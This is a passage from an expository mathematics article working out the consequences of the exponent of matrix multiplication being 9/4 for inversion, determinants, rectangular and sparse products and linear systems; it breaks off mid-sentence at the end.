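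Each call requires one inversion of a triangular matrix, two smaller factorizations and a few products. At the top level, the products take on the order of n·m^(5/4) operations, because W splits into about n/m square pieces. Each further level has twice as many factorizations with half as many rows each, so the operation count is multiplied by 2·2^(−5/4) = 2^(−1/4) ≈ 0.84. The counts form a convergent series whose sum is about 6.3 times its first term. With ω = 9/4, Holtz and Shomron's general bound of O(n·m^(ω−1+ε)) becomes O(n·m^(5/4+ε)), or O(n^(9/4+ε)) for square matrices. If products took exactly n² operations, every level would take the same number of operations and the total would gain a factor of log n.

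The factorization also gives the inverse, P⁻¹U⁻¹L⁻¹, of any invertible matrix over any field. The block formula always works for inverting U and L, since the diagonal blocks of an invertible triangular matrix are invertible. The determinant is the product of the diagonal entries of U, with a minus sign if P is an odd permutation. Computing it takes n − 1 further multiplications, so determinants also have exponent at most 9/4.

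### Multiplying matrices by inverting one

For the lower bound, take two n by n matrices A and B and place them in a triangular matrix of side 3n:

```
      | I  A  0 |             | I  −A  AB |
T  =  | 0  I  B |      T⁻¹ =  | 0   I  −B |
      | 0  0  I |             | 0   0   I |
```

To check the inverse, write T = I + K, where K contains only the blocks A and B. Then the only nonzero block of K² is AB, in the top right corner, and K³ = 0. So (I + K)(I − K + K²) = I + K³ = I.

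A circuit that inverts matrices of side N = 3n thus also multiplies matrices of side n. By OpenAI's bound of n^(9/4)/2 for the product, it needs at least

(N/3)^(9/4)/2 = N^(9/4)/(2·3^(9/4)) ≈ N^(9/4)/23.7

multiplications and divisions when N is divisible by 3. The exponent of inversion is therefore exactly 9/4. The constant is weak, and the bound exceeds N² only when N is above 314,928. Since T is triangular, the exponent is the same for inverting triangular matrices alone.

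### When the circuit divides by zero

The reduction has a gap if the circuit uses division. A circuit that is correct for a matrix of variables may divide by an expression that is zero for every matrix of the form T. For example, a circuit can compute the determinant ad − bc of a 2 by 2 matrix as c·(ad/c − b). This is a correct formal identity, but it divides by c, the bottom left entry, which is 0 in an upper triangular matrix.

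A constant matrix G closes the gap. Instead of T, give the circuit the matrix TG, and recover the inverse of T from

T⁻¹ = G·(TG)⁻¹.

The circuit has finitely many divisors, each a nonzero rational function of the matrix entries, so over an infinite field some invertible G makes them all nonzero. When A = B = 0, the matrix TG equals G, so no divisor vanishes there, and none is identically zero as a function of A and B. If the field is finite, we may have to enlarge it first.

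In the 2 by 2 case, let T have the rows (1, t) and (0, 1), and let G have the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Then TG has the rows (1+t, t) and (1, 1), and we can safely divide by its bottom left entry because it is 1. The inverse of TG has the rows (1, −t) and (−1, 1+t). Multiplying this inverse on the left by G gives T⁻¹, which has the rows (1, −t) and (0, 1).

Multiplying by G involves only constants, so it doesn't change the number of counted multiplications and divisions. The bound N^(9/4)/23.7 therefore also holds for circuits with division.

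A smaller matrix gives a better constant. Let Y be the matrix of side 2n from the squaring argument, with A at the top right and B at the bottom left, and let z be an extra variable. Then

(I + zY)⁻¹ = I − zY + z²Y² − z³Y³ + …,

and the coefficient of z² is Y², which contains AB. *Approximating the Determinant of Well-Conditioned Matrices by Shallow Circuits* (2019) traces the extraction of such a coefficient from a circuit back to Strassen. For z², it is the same truncation that removes divisions, so the number of multiplications and divisions does not increase. (If the circuit is undefined at I, multiplying by a constant G helps here too.) Inverting a matrix of even side N therefore takes at least (N/2)^(9/4)/2 ≈ N^(9/4)/9.5 multiplications and divisions, which exceeds N² once N is above 8,192.

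### All partial derivatives for five times the price

Multiplying matrices with a determinant circuit requires getting many numbers out of a circuit that computes only one. Walter Baur and Volker Strassen found a way to do this in 1983. In the form given in *Algorithmic Applications of Baur-Strassen's Theorem* (2012), their theorem is that if a circuit computes a function f with s operations, another circuit computes f and all its partial derivatives with at most 5s operations, regardless of the number of variables. Computing the derivatives one at a time would take on the order of s operations for each of the determinant's n² variables.

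The proof uses the chain rule, starting from the output. Write D(g) for the derivative of f with respect to an intermediate result g, so that D(f) = 1. Set all other derivatives to zero at first, and then go through the operations in reverse order:

- For g = u + v, add D(g) to both D(u) and D(v).
- For g = u − v, add D(g) to D(u) and subtract it from D(v).
- For g = u·v, add D(g)·v to D(u) and D(g)·u to D(v).
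- For g = u/v, add D(g)/v to D(u) and subtract (D(g)/v)·g from D(v).

By the time the procedure reaches g, it has handled every later operation that uses g, so D(g) is complete. Each operation of the original circuit adds at most four new ones, which gives the factor of 5. Oliveira measures a circuit by its wires instead of its operations and gets a factor of 4. Oliveira also notes that machine learning researchers independently discovered the same procedure, which they call backpropagation.

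Jacques Morgenstern turned this into a short induction in 1985. It starts by treating every intermediate result as an independent variable, so the last result, f, has derivative 1 with respect to itself and 0 with respect to everything else. It then replaces these variables by their formulas one at a time, starting with the last, and each replacement changes at most two derivatives. *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (2026) uses the same induction to extend the theorem to circuits with additional kinds of operation. *Lower bounds for planar Arithmetic Circuits* (2025) describes the resulting circuit as a copy of the original joined to its mirror image.

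If we don't count additions and multiplications by constants, the factor drops from 5 to 3, because each remaining multiplication or division adds only two new ones. The new circuit divides only by expressions that the old one divided by, so it is defined for the same inputs.

### From the determinant to the inverse

The derivatives of a determinant are the entries of the inverse, up to a common factor. Expanding det X along row i gives a sum of terms x_ij·c_ij. Here c_ij is, up to sign, the determinant of what is left of X after deleting row i and column j. None of these cofactors contains an entry of row i, so the derivative of det X with respect to x_ij is c_ij. Cramer's rule then gives

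(X⁻¹)_ji = (1/det X) · ∂(det X)/∂x_ij.

For example, let X have the rows (4,3) and (2,2). Gaussian elimination computes its determinant in four operations. The table lists them in reverse, with the derivatives from the chain rule.

| Operation | Value | Derivative of d with respect to the result |
|---|---|---|
| d = x₁₁·u | 2 | 1 |
| u = x₂₂ − t | 0.5 | x₁₁ = 4 |
| t = r·x₁₂ | 1.5 | −4 |
| r = x₂₁/x₁₁ | 0.5 | −4·x₁₂ = −12 |

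The same computation gives the derivatives with respect to the entries of X. The derivative is 4 for x₂₂, from the second row of the table, −4·r = −2 for x₁₂, and −12/x₁₁ = −3 for x₂₁. Since x₁₁ appears in both d and r, its derivative is the sum of u = 0.5 and 3·r = 1.5, which is 2. Swapping the two off-diagonal derivatives and dividing all four by d = 2 gives the inverse, with rows (1, −1.5) and (−1, 2).

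A determinant circuit with s operations therefore becomes an inversion circuit with at most 5s operations plus about n² for the final divisions. Because inversion has exponent 9/4, determinants have exponent at least 9/4, which matches the upper bound from Bunch and Hopcroft's method.

Applying the derivative circuit directly to TG, the matrix of side N = 3n from the inversion argument, gives an explicit constant. The determinant of T is 1, so det(TG) = det G is a constant, and the final divisions by it are not counted. If the determinant circuit uses s multiplications and divisions, then 3s is at least n^(9/4)/2, so s is at least about N^(9/4)/71. This bound exceeds N² only for N above 25 million. The argument removes divisions only from the resulting circuit for AB, whose entries have degree 2, and never from the circuit for the determinant, which has degree N.

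The lower bound also applies to LU factorization, because the determinant can be computed from a factorization with N − 1 multiplications along the diagonal of U. Holtz and Shomron argue in the same way that matrix multiplication, LU factorization and determinants have the same exponent.

### Other problems with exponent exactly 9/4

*Tensors in computations* (2021) summarizes chapter 16 of the 1997 textbook by Bürgisser, Clausen and Shokrollahi in a list of ten problems whose exponents are "equal to or bounded by" ω. With ω = 9/4, each exponent is therefore at most 9/4, but the list doesn't show which are exactly 9/4.

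The characteristic polynomial of M, det(xI − M), has exponent exactly 9/4. Setting x = 0 gives the determinant of M up to sign, so the lower bound for the determinant also applies to the characteristic polynomial. Keller-Gehrig made the first major advance toward the upper bound, and Pernet and Storjohann later matched the running time of matrix multiplication with a randomized algorithm. *Deterministic computation of the characteristic polynomial in the time of matrix multiplication* (2020) removed the randomness. Its theorem requires a multiplication routine that uses O(n^ω) operations for some ω > 2. We now know that every multiplication routine satisfies this condition, because no exponent below 9/4 is possible.

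Elimination gives the upper bound for computing a basis of the kernel, the set of vectors that a matrix sends to zero. *Stabilizer circuit verification* (2023) writes a matrix as BR, where B is invertible and R is in reduced row-echelon form, and reads a kernel basis off R. For instance, if R has the rows (1,0,2) and (0,1,3), the third column has no pivot and gives the basis vector (−2,−3,1).

The lower bound is less obvious because a kernel has many bases and the circuit may output any of them. Bürgisser, Karpinski and Lickteig proved in 1991 that the exponent is ω nonetheless. For n by 2n matrices, a short argument gives the same result. Write the input as (I + Z₁ | Z₂), and write the basis as the columns of a matrix with an upper half U and a lower half V, so that

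(I + Z₁)U + Z₂V = 0.

Multiplying by constant matrices, one can assume that the circuit is defined at Z₁ = Z₂ = 0 and that its output there is U = 0 and V = I. Comparing terms of degree 1 shows that the linear part of U is −Z₂. Comparing terms of degree 2 shows that the quadratic part of U is

Z₁Z₂ − Z₂V₁,

where V₁ is the linear part of V and depends on the circuit's choice of basis. Now set the top half of the rows of Z₂ to zero. The top half of Z₂V₁ is then zero too, whatever V₁ is. What remains in the top half is the product of the upper right quarter of Z₁ and the lower half of Z₂. Both are arbitrary, so the circuit multiplies matrices of side n/2, and it needs at least (n/2)^(9/4)/2 multiplications and divisions. The kernel problem therefore has exponent exactly 9/4.

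Finding an orthogonal basis for a symmetric matrix S also has exponent 9/4. Such a basis consists of linearly independent vectors v₁, …, v_d with v_iᵀSv_j = 0 whenever i ≠ j. *Optimal algorithms of Gram-Schmidt type* (2009) gives an algorithm that uses O(d^ω) operations. It also uses a theorem from the same textbook to show that this exponent is the best possible in general if ω > 2, which is true because ω = 9/4.

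QR factorization writes a real invertible matrix M as QR, where Q is orthogonal and R is upper triangular. It requires square roots, so an ordinary arithmetic circuit cannot compute it, but both halves of the argument still work if we allow square roots as operations. For the upper bound, a symmetric version of block elimination factors MᵀM as RᵀR, and then Q = MR⁻¹. For the lower bound, the product of the diagonal entries of R is the determinant of M up to sign. The chain rule applies to square roots as easily as to divisions, since the derivative of √u is 1/(2√u), and square roots also expand into constant, linear and quadratic parts around any point where u is positive. QR factorization therefore also has exponent exactly 9/4.

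### Why the rank has only an upper bound

Elimination also computes the rank of a matrix in O(n^(9/4+ε)) operations, but no one has found a reduction from matrix multiplication to computing the rank. An n × n matrix of variables has rank n, so a circuit that outputs the constant n is formally correct. All the difficulty comes from singular matrices, and handling them requires a program that tests whether numbers are zero.

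Baur and Strassen's theorem doesn't help with the rank, which is an integer and has no useful derivatives. A program can also test whether a matrix is singular without computing its determinant, either by computing another expression that is zero for the same matrices or by using a series of different tests. The exponent for computing the rank, and for testing singularity, is therefore known only to lie between 2 and 9/4. The same is true of solving a single linear system.

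## Working out the exponent for rectangular matrices

Many algorithms multiply a tall, thin matrix by a short, wide one, and the exponent for this product depends on the matrices' shapes. The exponent ω(a,b,c) is the smallest number such that, for every ε > 0, n^(ω(a,b,c)+ε) arithmetic operations are enough to multiply an n^a × n^b matrix by an n^b × n^c matrix for all large enough n. The square exponent ω is the case a = b = c = 1. The most common rectangular case is an n × n^k matrix times an n^k × n matrix, and its exponent, ω(1,k,1), is written ω(k).

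The output of that product has n² entries for every k, so ω(k) is at least 2. For k = 0, the product is a column times a row, which takes only n² multiplications. The dual exponent α is the largest k for which ω(k) is still 2. Its value is 1/2, whereas it would be at least 1 if ω were 2. A short formula gives the exponent for every shape.

### The formula

On 9 October 2026, a week after OpenAI released its upper bound for squares, Uznański (2026), in *Rectangular matrix multiplication from polynomial products*, extended the argument to rectangles:

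- ω(k) = 2 for k between 0 and 1/2
- ω(k) ≤ 1 + k + 1/(4k) for k ≥ 1/2

Uznański takes no credit for the work and attributes the proofs and text to OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The laser method had given only a lower bound of 0.321334 for α, and OpenAI had then raised the bound to 0.465 over the complex numbers, as Amanov and colleagues recount. Uznański's proof covers fields of characteristic zero, such as the rational and complex numbers, and Amanov and colleagues extended it to every field.

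For a general shape, sort the three exponents so that a ≥ b ≥ c. Then

- ω(a,b,c) = a + b if c ≤ ab/(a+b)
- ω(a,b,c) ≤ (ab + bc + ca)²/(4abc) otherwise

In the first case, the largest of the three matrices has n^(a+b) entries, so no algorithm can achieve an exponent below a + b. We can sort a, b and c because their order does not affect the exponent. *Faster Deterministic All-Pairs Shortest Paths with Real Edge Weights* (2026) explains that this is because the rectangular exponent is the same for arithmetic operations as for tensor rank, and tensor rank is symmetric in the three index sets.

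For example, multiplying an n by n matrix by √n vectors is a product of shape (1, 1, 1/2). Multiplying by one vector at a time takes n^2.5 multiplications. Since 1/2 equals the threshold ab/(a+b), the exponent is 2, the same as for reading the matrix once. For the shape (3, 2, 2), the third entry, 2, is above the threshold of 6/5, so the second case applies and the exponent is 16²/48 ≈ 5.33, compared with 5 for reading the largest matrix.

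Uznański writes O(n²) for n^(2+o(1)), which leaves room for factors that grow more slowly than any power of n.

### Cutting a rectangle into squares

A common mistake is to cut the rectangles into squares and apply ω = 9/4 to each piece. For k below 1, the squares have side n^k. Each of the two matrices consists of n^(1−k) of them, and every square of the first has to be multiplied by every square of the second. That makes n^(2−2k) products, each with about n^(9k/4) operations, for a total exponent of

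2 − 2k + 9k/4 = 2 + k/4.

For k above 1, cutting the inner dimension into n^(k−1) pieces of length n gives an exponent of k − 1 + 9/4 = k + 5/4. Both results are valid upper bounds, but too high for every k except 0 and 1.

| k | Cutting into squares | Uznański's bound | Exponent wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.125 | 2 | 0.125 |
| 0.6 | 2.15 | 2.0167 | 0.1333 |
| 0.8 | 2.2 | 2.1125 | 0.0875 |
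| 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2.75 | 2.6667 | 0.0833 |
| 2 | 3.25 | 3.125 | 0.125 |

For k below 1, the waste reaches its maximum of 0.134 at k = 1/√3 ≈ 0.58. For k above 1, the waste is 1/4 − 1/(4k), which approaches 1/4 as the inner dimension grows.

A milder version of the mistake comes from older theorems that state a running time in terms of both ω and α. They often bound ω(k) by the straight line from 2 at k = α to ω at k = 1. With the new values, that line is 1.75 + k/2, which gives 2.15 at k = 0.8. The true curve is up to 0.043 below the line, so it is better to insert the formula for ω(k) into the step of the proof that uses it.

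### Three numbers for each spectral point

Uznański's proof uses the spectral points from Strassen's theory, under the name "tensor characters". A tensor's asymptotic rank is the largest value that any of them assigns to it.

A matrix product has three index sets: the rows, the inner index that the multiplication sums over, and the columns. A spectral point treats them separately. If one index set has q elements and the other two have one each, the spectral point assigns the value q^p, where p lies between 0 and 1. This gives three numbers, p₁ for the rows, p₂ for the inner index and p₃ for the columns, which Uznański calls the dot-product parameters. They are the lengths of the three wires in the triangle picture of matrix multiplication. Values multiply when tensors do, so the value of an n^a by n^b by n^c product is n to the power

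a·p₁ + b·p₂ + c·p₃.

The exponent ω(a,b,c) is therefore the maximum of this sum over all spectral points. It is convex because it is a maximum of linear functions, so the straight-line bound above is valid.

If all three parameters could be 1, every product would take as many operations as the school method. Uznański proves that they cannot all be large, because every spectral point satisfies

arccos √p₁ + arccos √p₂ + arccos √p₃ ≥ π/2.

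If each parameter is written as the squared cosine of an angle, the three angles add up to at least 90 degrees. When all three parameters are equal, each angle is at least 30 degrees and each parameter is at most 3/4, so their sum is at most 9/4. When two parameters are 1, their angles are 0, so the third angle is 90 degrees and the third parameter is 0.

OpenAI's proof for squares did not need this much detail. As Li explains, it replaced the three parameters by their average, which loses too much information for rectangles. The average shows only that p₁ + p₂ + p₃ ≤ 9/4. The triple (1, 1/4, 1) meets this condition, and for k = 1/2 its total is 1 + 1/8 + 1 = 2.125, the same as cutting into squares gives. The angular constraint rules this triple out because its angles are 0, 60 and 0 degrees.

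### Maximizing the total

For the shape (1,k,1), the quantity to maximize is p₁ + k·p₂ + p₃. For a fixed sum of the first and third angles, p₁ + p₃ is largest when the two angles are equal, so let both parameters be p = cos²θ. It is enough to consider θ up to 45 degrees, because beyond that the total is below 1 + k. The second angle is then at least 90° − 2θ, so p₂ is at most

cos²(90° − 2θ) = sin²(2θ) = 4p(1−p).

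This leaves a quadratic in one variable,

2p + 4k·p(1−p),

with its peak at p = 1/2 + 1/(4k). If k is at most 1/2, the peak is at p = 1 or beyond. Since p cannot exceed 1, the maximum is at p = 1, where the total is 2 and the inner index contributes nothing. If k is larger, the value at the peak is (1+2k)²/(4k), which equals 1 + k + 1/(4k). At k = 0.8, for instance, p = 0.8125 and p₂ = 0.609, and the total is 1.625 + 0.8 × 0.609 = 2.1125.

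For general shapes, Uznański uses an inequality due to Wolstenholme. If three angles β₁, β₂ and β₃ add up to 180 degrees, then for all real numbers u, v and w,

2(vw·cos β₁ + wu·cos β₂ + uv·cos β₃) ≤ u² + v² + w².

It holds because the right side minus the left side is a sum of two squares,

(u − v·cos β₃ − w·cos β₂)² + (v·sin β₃ − w·sin β₂)².

Take each β to be twice the corresponding angle of the spectral point, and set u = √(bc/a), v = √(ac/b) and w = √(ab/c), so that vw = a, wu = b and uv = c. Since cos²θ = (1 + cos 2θ)/2, the inequality gives

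a·p₁ + b·p₂ + c·p₃ ≤ (a+b+c)/2 + (ab/c + ac/b + bc/a)/4.

The right side equals (u+v+w)²/4, which is the formula (ab+bc+ca)²/(4abc). Zhou proved a constraint on corner weights for all spectral points, and it gives the same bound directly with u, v and w as the weights.

If c is below the threshold ab/(a+b), the formula gives too high a value, and for c = 0 the value is not finite. But raising c to the threshold can only increase the total, and at the threshold the formula gives a + b. This proves the first case.

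### Where the angular constraint comes from

The constraint comes from polynomial multiplication. Let f(r,s) be the value that a given spectral point assigns to the product of a polynomial with r coefficients and one with s coefficients. Such a product takes r+s−1 multiplications, so f(r,s) is at most r+s−1. Two constructions relate the values of f for different r and s.

The first starts from two products of the same polynomial F with polynomials of length s, and produces its products with polynomials of lengths s+1 and s−1. For s = 2, the goal is to find F·P and F·H, where P = P₀ + P₁z + P₂z² and H is a constant. Let ε be a formal parameter, and multiply F by

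- B = H/ε + P₂z
- A = P − zB = P₀ + (P₁ − H/ε)z

Both have two coefficients. Adding F·A and z·F·B gives F·P. Multiplying F·B by ε gives F·H + ε·P₂·z·F, which tends to F·H as ε goes to zero.

The second construction gets three small products from a large one. It multiplies F, which has r coefficients, by a polynomial with 3s+r−1 coefficients. The lowest s coefficients and the highest s coefficients of the long polynomial each give an r by s product. The s+r−1 coefficients between them give the middle s coefficients of a third product, once a factor ε removes the overlaps. As a tensor, this middle part is also an r by s product, with the second input and the output exchanged. This exchange links the different orientations of polynomial multiplication, which in turn links the three parameters.

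In both constructions, several products share the factor F. The value of q equal products that share F is q^p times the value of one, where p is one of the three parameters. The 1/p-th power of their combined value is therefore the sum of the 1/p-th powers of their individual values. Uznański proves that when the parts are unequal, the 1/p-th power of the value of the whole is at least the sum of the 1/p-th powers of the values of the parts. The proof takes a high tensor power, groups the resulting blocks by how often each part occurs in them, and adds up the groups with the multinomial theorem.

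The first construction implies that f(r,s)^(1/p) is concave in s. Together with the second construction, this means that f(r,s)^(1/p) is nearly proportional to s + c·r for long polynomials, where the offset c is a nonnegative constant. The version with the second input and the output exchanged has the same growth rate but its own offset, and the two offsets sum to at most 1.

Finally, let both polynomials grow by the same factor. After a suitable rescaling, the value grows by that factor too. Comparing this with the growth from lengthening each polynomial separately gives

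1 ≥ p·s/(s + c·r) + p′·r/(r + c′·s)

for all r and s. Here p and p′ are the parameters for sharing the first and the second polynomial, and c and c′ are the matching offsets. In the symmetric case, both parameters are p and all offsets are equal, so each offset is at most 1/2. Setting r = s gives 1 ≥ 2p/(1 + 1/2), so p is at most 3/4.

In the general case, Uznański picks the ratio r/s for which the inequality is hardest to satisfy. This shows that √(cc′) is at least the cosine of the sum of the two angles. Each pair of parameters gives one such condition. If the three angles added up to less than 90 degrees, the offsets would have to exceed their limits.

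### What the square result gives from below

The lower bound ω ≥ 9/4 also limits rectangular products, because one can build a large square product out of three rectangular ones. The shapes (a,b,c), (b,c,a) and (c,a,b) all have the same exponent. Use the first for a grid of blocks, the second for the blocks inside each block, and the third for the entries inside those. The left matrix then has n^a·n^b·n^c rows and n^b·n^c·n^a columns, and so does the right one. An algorithm for the shape (a,b,c) therefore multiplies square matrices of side n^(a+b+c) with exponent 3·ω(a,b,c), measured in n. Since this is at least (9/4)(a+b+c),

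ω(a,b,c) ≥ (3/4)(a+b+c).

For the shape (1,k,1), the lower bound is (3/4)(2+k). It exceeds 2 when k > 2/3, so α is at most 2/3. At k = 0.8, the lower bound is 2.1 and the upper bound is 2.1125. At k = 1.5, they are 2.625 and 2.667. For k ≥ 2, the lower bound is no better than 1+k, the exponent for reading the inputs.

The rotation argument is not sharp because it in effect uses the same spectral point for every shape. The tripod that gives ω = 9/4 has p₁ = p₂ = p₃ = 3/4, so its total is (3/4)(a+b+c). For a rectangle, a different spectral point may have a higher total. Proving that 2.1125 is the right exponent at k = 0.8 requires a spectral point with parameters 0.8125, 0.609 and 0.8125. These are the distances between the tips of a tripod with arms of length about 0.305, 0.305 and 0.508.

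### The exact exponents

Such spectral points exist for every shape. Zhou states that the exact rectangular formula follows from the same geometric approach as OpenAI's November theorem, and cites a follow-up paper titled *The exponents for rectangular matrix multiplication are also tight*. Uznański's upper bounds are therefore equalities. For a ≥ b ≥ c > 0,

- ω(a,b,c) = a + b if c ≤ ab/(a+b)
- ω(a,b,c) = (ab + bc + ca)²/(4abc) if c ≥ ab/(a+b)

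In particular, ω(k) = 1 + k + 1/(4k) for all k ≥ 1/2, and α is exactly 1/2.

The first case was already exact in October, since it needs no lower bound beyond the size of the matrices. OpenAI's November release settled the square case, and Maier reports that it also has corollaries for products with one short dimension, besides the rectangular statements in its Lean files. The follow-up paper gives the full formula for the second case. Amanov and colleagues proved a barrier for OpenAI's October ingredients that also covered the rectangular bounds, and we now know that no other ingredients can improve those bounds.

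Zhou also describes which triples of parameters can occur. They form a spectrahedron, a convex set defined by a linear matrix inequality. This answers a question of Strassen's about rectangular products. According to Li, the three parameters add up to at least 2, so their sum is between 2 and 9/4 for every spectral point.

As in the square case, the exponent gives a bound for particular sizes. A circuit that multiplies an n by n^k matrix by an n^k by n matrix needs at least half of n^ω(k) multiplications and divisions. For a 100,000 by 10,000 matrix times a 10,000 by 100,000 matrix, n is 10⁵ and k is 0.8, so the circuit needs at least 10^(5 × 2.1125)/2, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁰. The output has 10¹⁰ entries, and the school method takes 10¹⁴ multiplications.

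The circuit lower bounds do not apply to programs that multiply Boolean matrices on a word RAM, so for them the formula is only an upper bound when k is between 1/2 and 1. For k up to 1/2, the exponent is still exactly 2, because these programs have to write the output.

### Multiplying sparse matrices

The value α = 1/2 is directly useful for multiplying sparse matrices, in which most entries are zero. Suppose A and B are n by n matrices with at most m nonzero entries each. For each inner index k, the obvious method multiplies every nonzero entry in column k of A by every nonzero entry in row k of B. If the column has c_k nonzero entries and the row has r_k, this takes c_k·r_k multiplications for each k.

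The method is fast unless the nonzero entries are concentrated in a few columns and rows. If m/n columns of A and the matching rows of B are completely full, it takes (m/n)·n² = mn multiplications. Yuster and Zwick's method treats the crowded columns separately, as a dense rectangular product:

1. Choose the n^r columns of A with the most nonzero entries, for some r between 0 and 1.
2. Multiply these columns by the matching rows of B as dense matrices. This is an n by n^r matrix times an n^r by n matrix, so it takes n^(ω(r)+o(1)) operations.
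3. Use the obvious method for all other columns, and add the two results.

The third step is fast because none of the remaining columns is very full. If one of them had more than m/n^r nonzero entries, each of the n^r chosen columns would have at least as many, and together they would have more than m. So c_k is at most m/n^r for every remaining column, and the number of multiplications is at most

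(m/n^r) · (sum of all r_k) ≤ m²/n^r.

The total is m²/n^r + n^(ω(r)+o(1)) operations, where m is the number of nonzero entries. When r = 1/2, the second term, which comes from the dense part, is n^(2+o(1)), and the first is at most n² as long as m ≤ n^1.25. Uznański concludes that matrices with up to n^1.25 nonzero entries can be multiplied in n^(2+o(1)) time. With the laser method's bound on α, the same calculation allowed only n^1.16 nonzero entries.

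If n = 10⁸ and m = 10¹⁰, each row has 100 nonzero entries on average, and the dense part has 10⁴ columns. The other columns have at most 10⁶ nonzero entries each and together need at most 10¹⁶ = n² multiplications. The obvious method can need mn = 10¹⁸.

For m between n and n^1.25, the exponent 2 is also best possible. If A is zero outside one full column and B is zero outside one full row, each has n nonzero entries, but all n² entries of the product can be nonzero.

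Cutting the dense part into squares would weaken the result, because the exponent of that part would be 2 + r/4, which exceeds 2 for every positive r. For m = n^1.25, the best choice would then be r = 0.4, where both parts have exponent 2.1.

With more than n^1.25 nonzero entries, the method needs a value of r above 1/2, and the dense part takes more than n² operations. For m = n^μ, one sets the exponents of the two parts equal, 2μ − r = 1 + r + 1/(4r), which gives

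r = (2μ − 1 + √((2μ−1)² − 2))/4.

At μ = 1.5, r is 0.854 and the running time has exponent 3 − 0.854 = 2.146. At μ = 1.625, r reaches 1 and the exponent reaches 9/4, so for μ ≥ 1.625 the method is no faster than ordinary dense multiplication.

In this middle range, the exponents are only upper bounds. Matrices with n^μ nonzero entries can contain a dense product of shape (1, μ−1, 1), so a circuit for that pattern of entries needs exponent at least ω(μ−1). At μ = 1.6, this lower bound is ω(0.6) = 2.017, while Yuster and Zwick's method gives an upper bound of 2.229.

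## Recomputing the cost of linear systems, linear programs and changing matrices

A system of n linear equations, Ax = b, has only n unknowns, while the inverse of A has n² entries. Bunch and Hopcroft's factorization solves the system in O(n^(9/4+ε)) operations, because substitution with the triangular factors adds only about n². But nobody has proved that a single system requires n^(9/4) operations, and sparse systems have faster algorithms. Algorithms for least squares, linear programming and updating an inverse when its matrix changes also rely on fast matrix products, so the new exponents give upper bounds for these problems too, mostly without matching lower bounds.

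### Why derivatives do not help with a single system

The lower bound for determinants relied on Baur and Strassen's theorem, which gives all partial derivatives of a function for at most five times the cost. To try the same with a linear system, choose a vector c and combine the solution into a single number, f = cᵀA⁻¹b. Its derivatives with respect to the entries of A are

∂f/∂a_ij = −y_i·x_j, where x = A⁻¹b and y = (Aᵀ)⁻¹c.

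All n² of them are products of entries from two vectors. One is the solution x that the circuit already computes, and the other solves a single system with the transposed matrix.

For instance, the matrix from the determinant example has rows (4, 3) and (2, 2), and its inverse has rows (1, −1.5) and (−1, 2). For b = (1, 1) and c = (1, 0), this gives x = (−0.5, 1) and y = (1, −1.5). The derivatives are 0.5 and −1 in the top row and −0.75 and 1.5 in the bottom row. The bottom row is −1.5 times the top row, so the four derivatives do not determine the inverse.

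Differentiating x_i with respect to b gives only row i of A⁻¹. If the circuit has s operations, applying the theorem n times, once per row, gives an inversion circuit with about 5ns operations. The lower bound for inversion then implies only that s is at least on the order of n^(5/4), which is less than the number of entries in A.

Bafna and Vyas (2021) wrote in *Optimal Fine-grained Hardness of Approximation of Linear Equations* that there was no known reduction from matrix multiplication to solving a linear system. According to *Hardness Self-Amplification in Linear Algebra and Fine-Grained Cryptography* (2026), there is also no known algorithm that solves dense systems, even random ones, in O(n^(ω−ε)) operations.

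Bafna and Vyas proved a conditional lower bound. They conjecture that computing the rank of a matrix with n columns and O(n) rows takes on the order of n^ω steps, even on a machine that handles exact real numbers. If so, solving linear systems takes n^ω steps up to logarithmic factors. The vector x = 0 gives an error Ax − b as long as b, and even finding an x that reduces the error to 1 − 1/n^100 times the length of b would be as hard as solving the system exactly.

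The reduction first turns the rank problem into the question of whether a linear system Ax = b has a solution. An unsolvable system can be arbitrarily close to a solvable one, so the reduction then widens the gap in two stages. After that, if the system has no solution, every x leaves an error at least nearly as long as b, so an approximate solver can tell the two cases apart.

With ω = 9/4, the conjecture is that computing the rank of an n × n matrix takes n^(9/4) steps, and it remains unproved. If ω were 2, it would be trivially true, because reading the matrix takes n² steps. Bafna and Vyas support it by noting that a faster rank algorithm would also speed up finding the size of a maximum matching (the largest set of edges with no shared endpoints) in a graph.

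### Least squares

When Ax = b has no solution, the least-squares method finds the x that minimizes the length of Ax − b. If the columns of A are linearly independent, x is the solution of the square system

AᵀAx = Aᵀb.

A least-squares problem whose matrix A has n^k rows and n columns, where k ≥ 1, can be solved by computing AᵀA and then solving the resulting n × n system. Computing AᵀA is a rectangular product of shape (1,k,1) and takes n^(1+k+1/(4k)+o(1)) operations, and solving the system takes no more. Square linear systems are a special case of least squares, so Bafna and Vyas's conditional lower bound also applies to least squares when k = 1.

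### Sparse systems

If A has m nonzero entries, multiplying it by a vector takes about m operations. Douglas Wiedemann's 1986 method solves Ax = b over a finite field using little more than such products. It computes b, Ab, A²b and so on, and takes the inner product of each with a random vector. The resulting numbers satisfy a linear recurrence, which with high probability gives a formula for A⁻¹b.

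The 2 by 2 matrix A above illustrates the method, with ordinary integers instead of a finite field. For b = (1,1) and u = (1,0), the first four inner products are 1, 7, 40 and 226. The third and fourth are each 6 times the previous one minus 2 times the one before that, as in 40 = 6·7 − 2·1. The same coefficients appear in the identity A² − 6A + 2I = 0, which gives A⁻¹ = (6I − A)/2. Since Ab = (7,4), the solution of Ax = b is (6b − Ab)/2 = (−0.5, 1).

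For a system with n unknowns whose matrix has m nonzero entries, the method needs about 2n matrix-vector products, which take O(mn) operations in total when m is at least n. If m is about n, the total is O(n²) operations.

Over the real numbers, the growth from 1 to 226 becomes a problem. After n multiplications the numbers have on the order of n log n digits, so each operation takes about n times as long. In exact arithmetic, the conjugate gradient method of 1952 also needs at most n products with A, but this guarantee is lost when numbers are rounded. Demmel, Dumitriu and Holtz showed that elimination with fast matrix products can run stably with rounding. Until 2020, it was therefore the fastest proven method even for sparse systems, unless their condition number was small. The condition number κ is the ratio between the largest and smallest factors by which A stretches a vector.

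Peng and Vempala (2020) broke this barrier in *Solving Sparse Linear Systems Faster than Matrix Multiplication*. Instead of multiplying one vector by A about n times, they start with n/k vectors and multiply each about k times, so the numbers grow only to about k words. For m ≈ n, these products take about n²k steps. The inner products of all these vectors form a matrix with only about 2k different blocks of side n/k. Under favourable assumptions, solving the system with this matrix takes about n^ω/k^(ω−2) steps. With ω = 9/4, the total is

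n²k + n^(9/4)/k^(1/4).

The two terms are equal at k = n^(1/5), which gives an exponent of 2.2. Peng and Vempala could not prove that the matrices in this version stay far enough from singular. They used a more restricted version with exponent (5ω−4)/(ω+1), which for ω = 9/4 is

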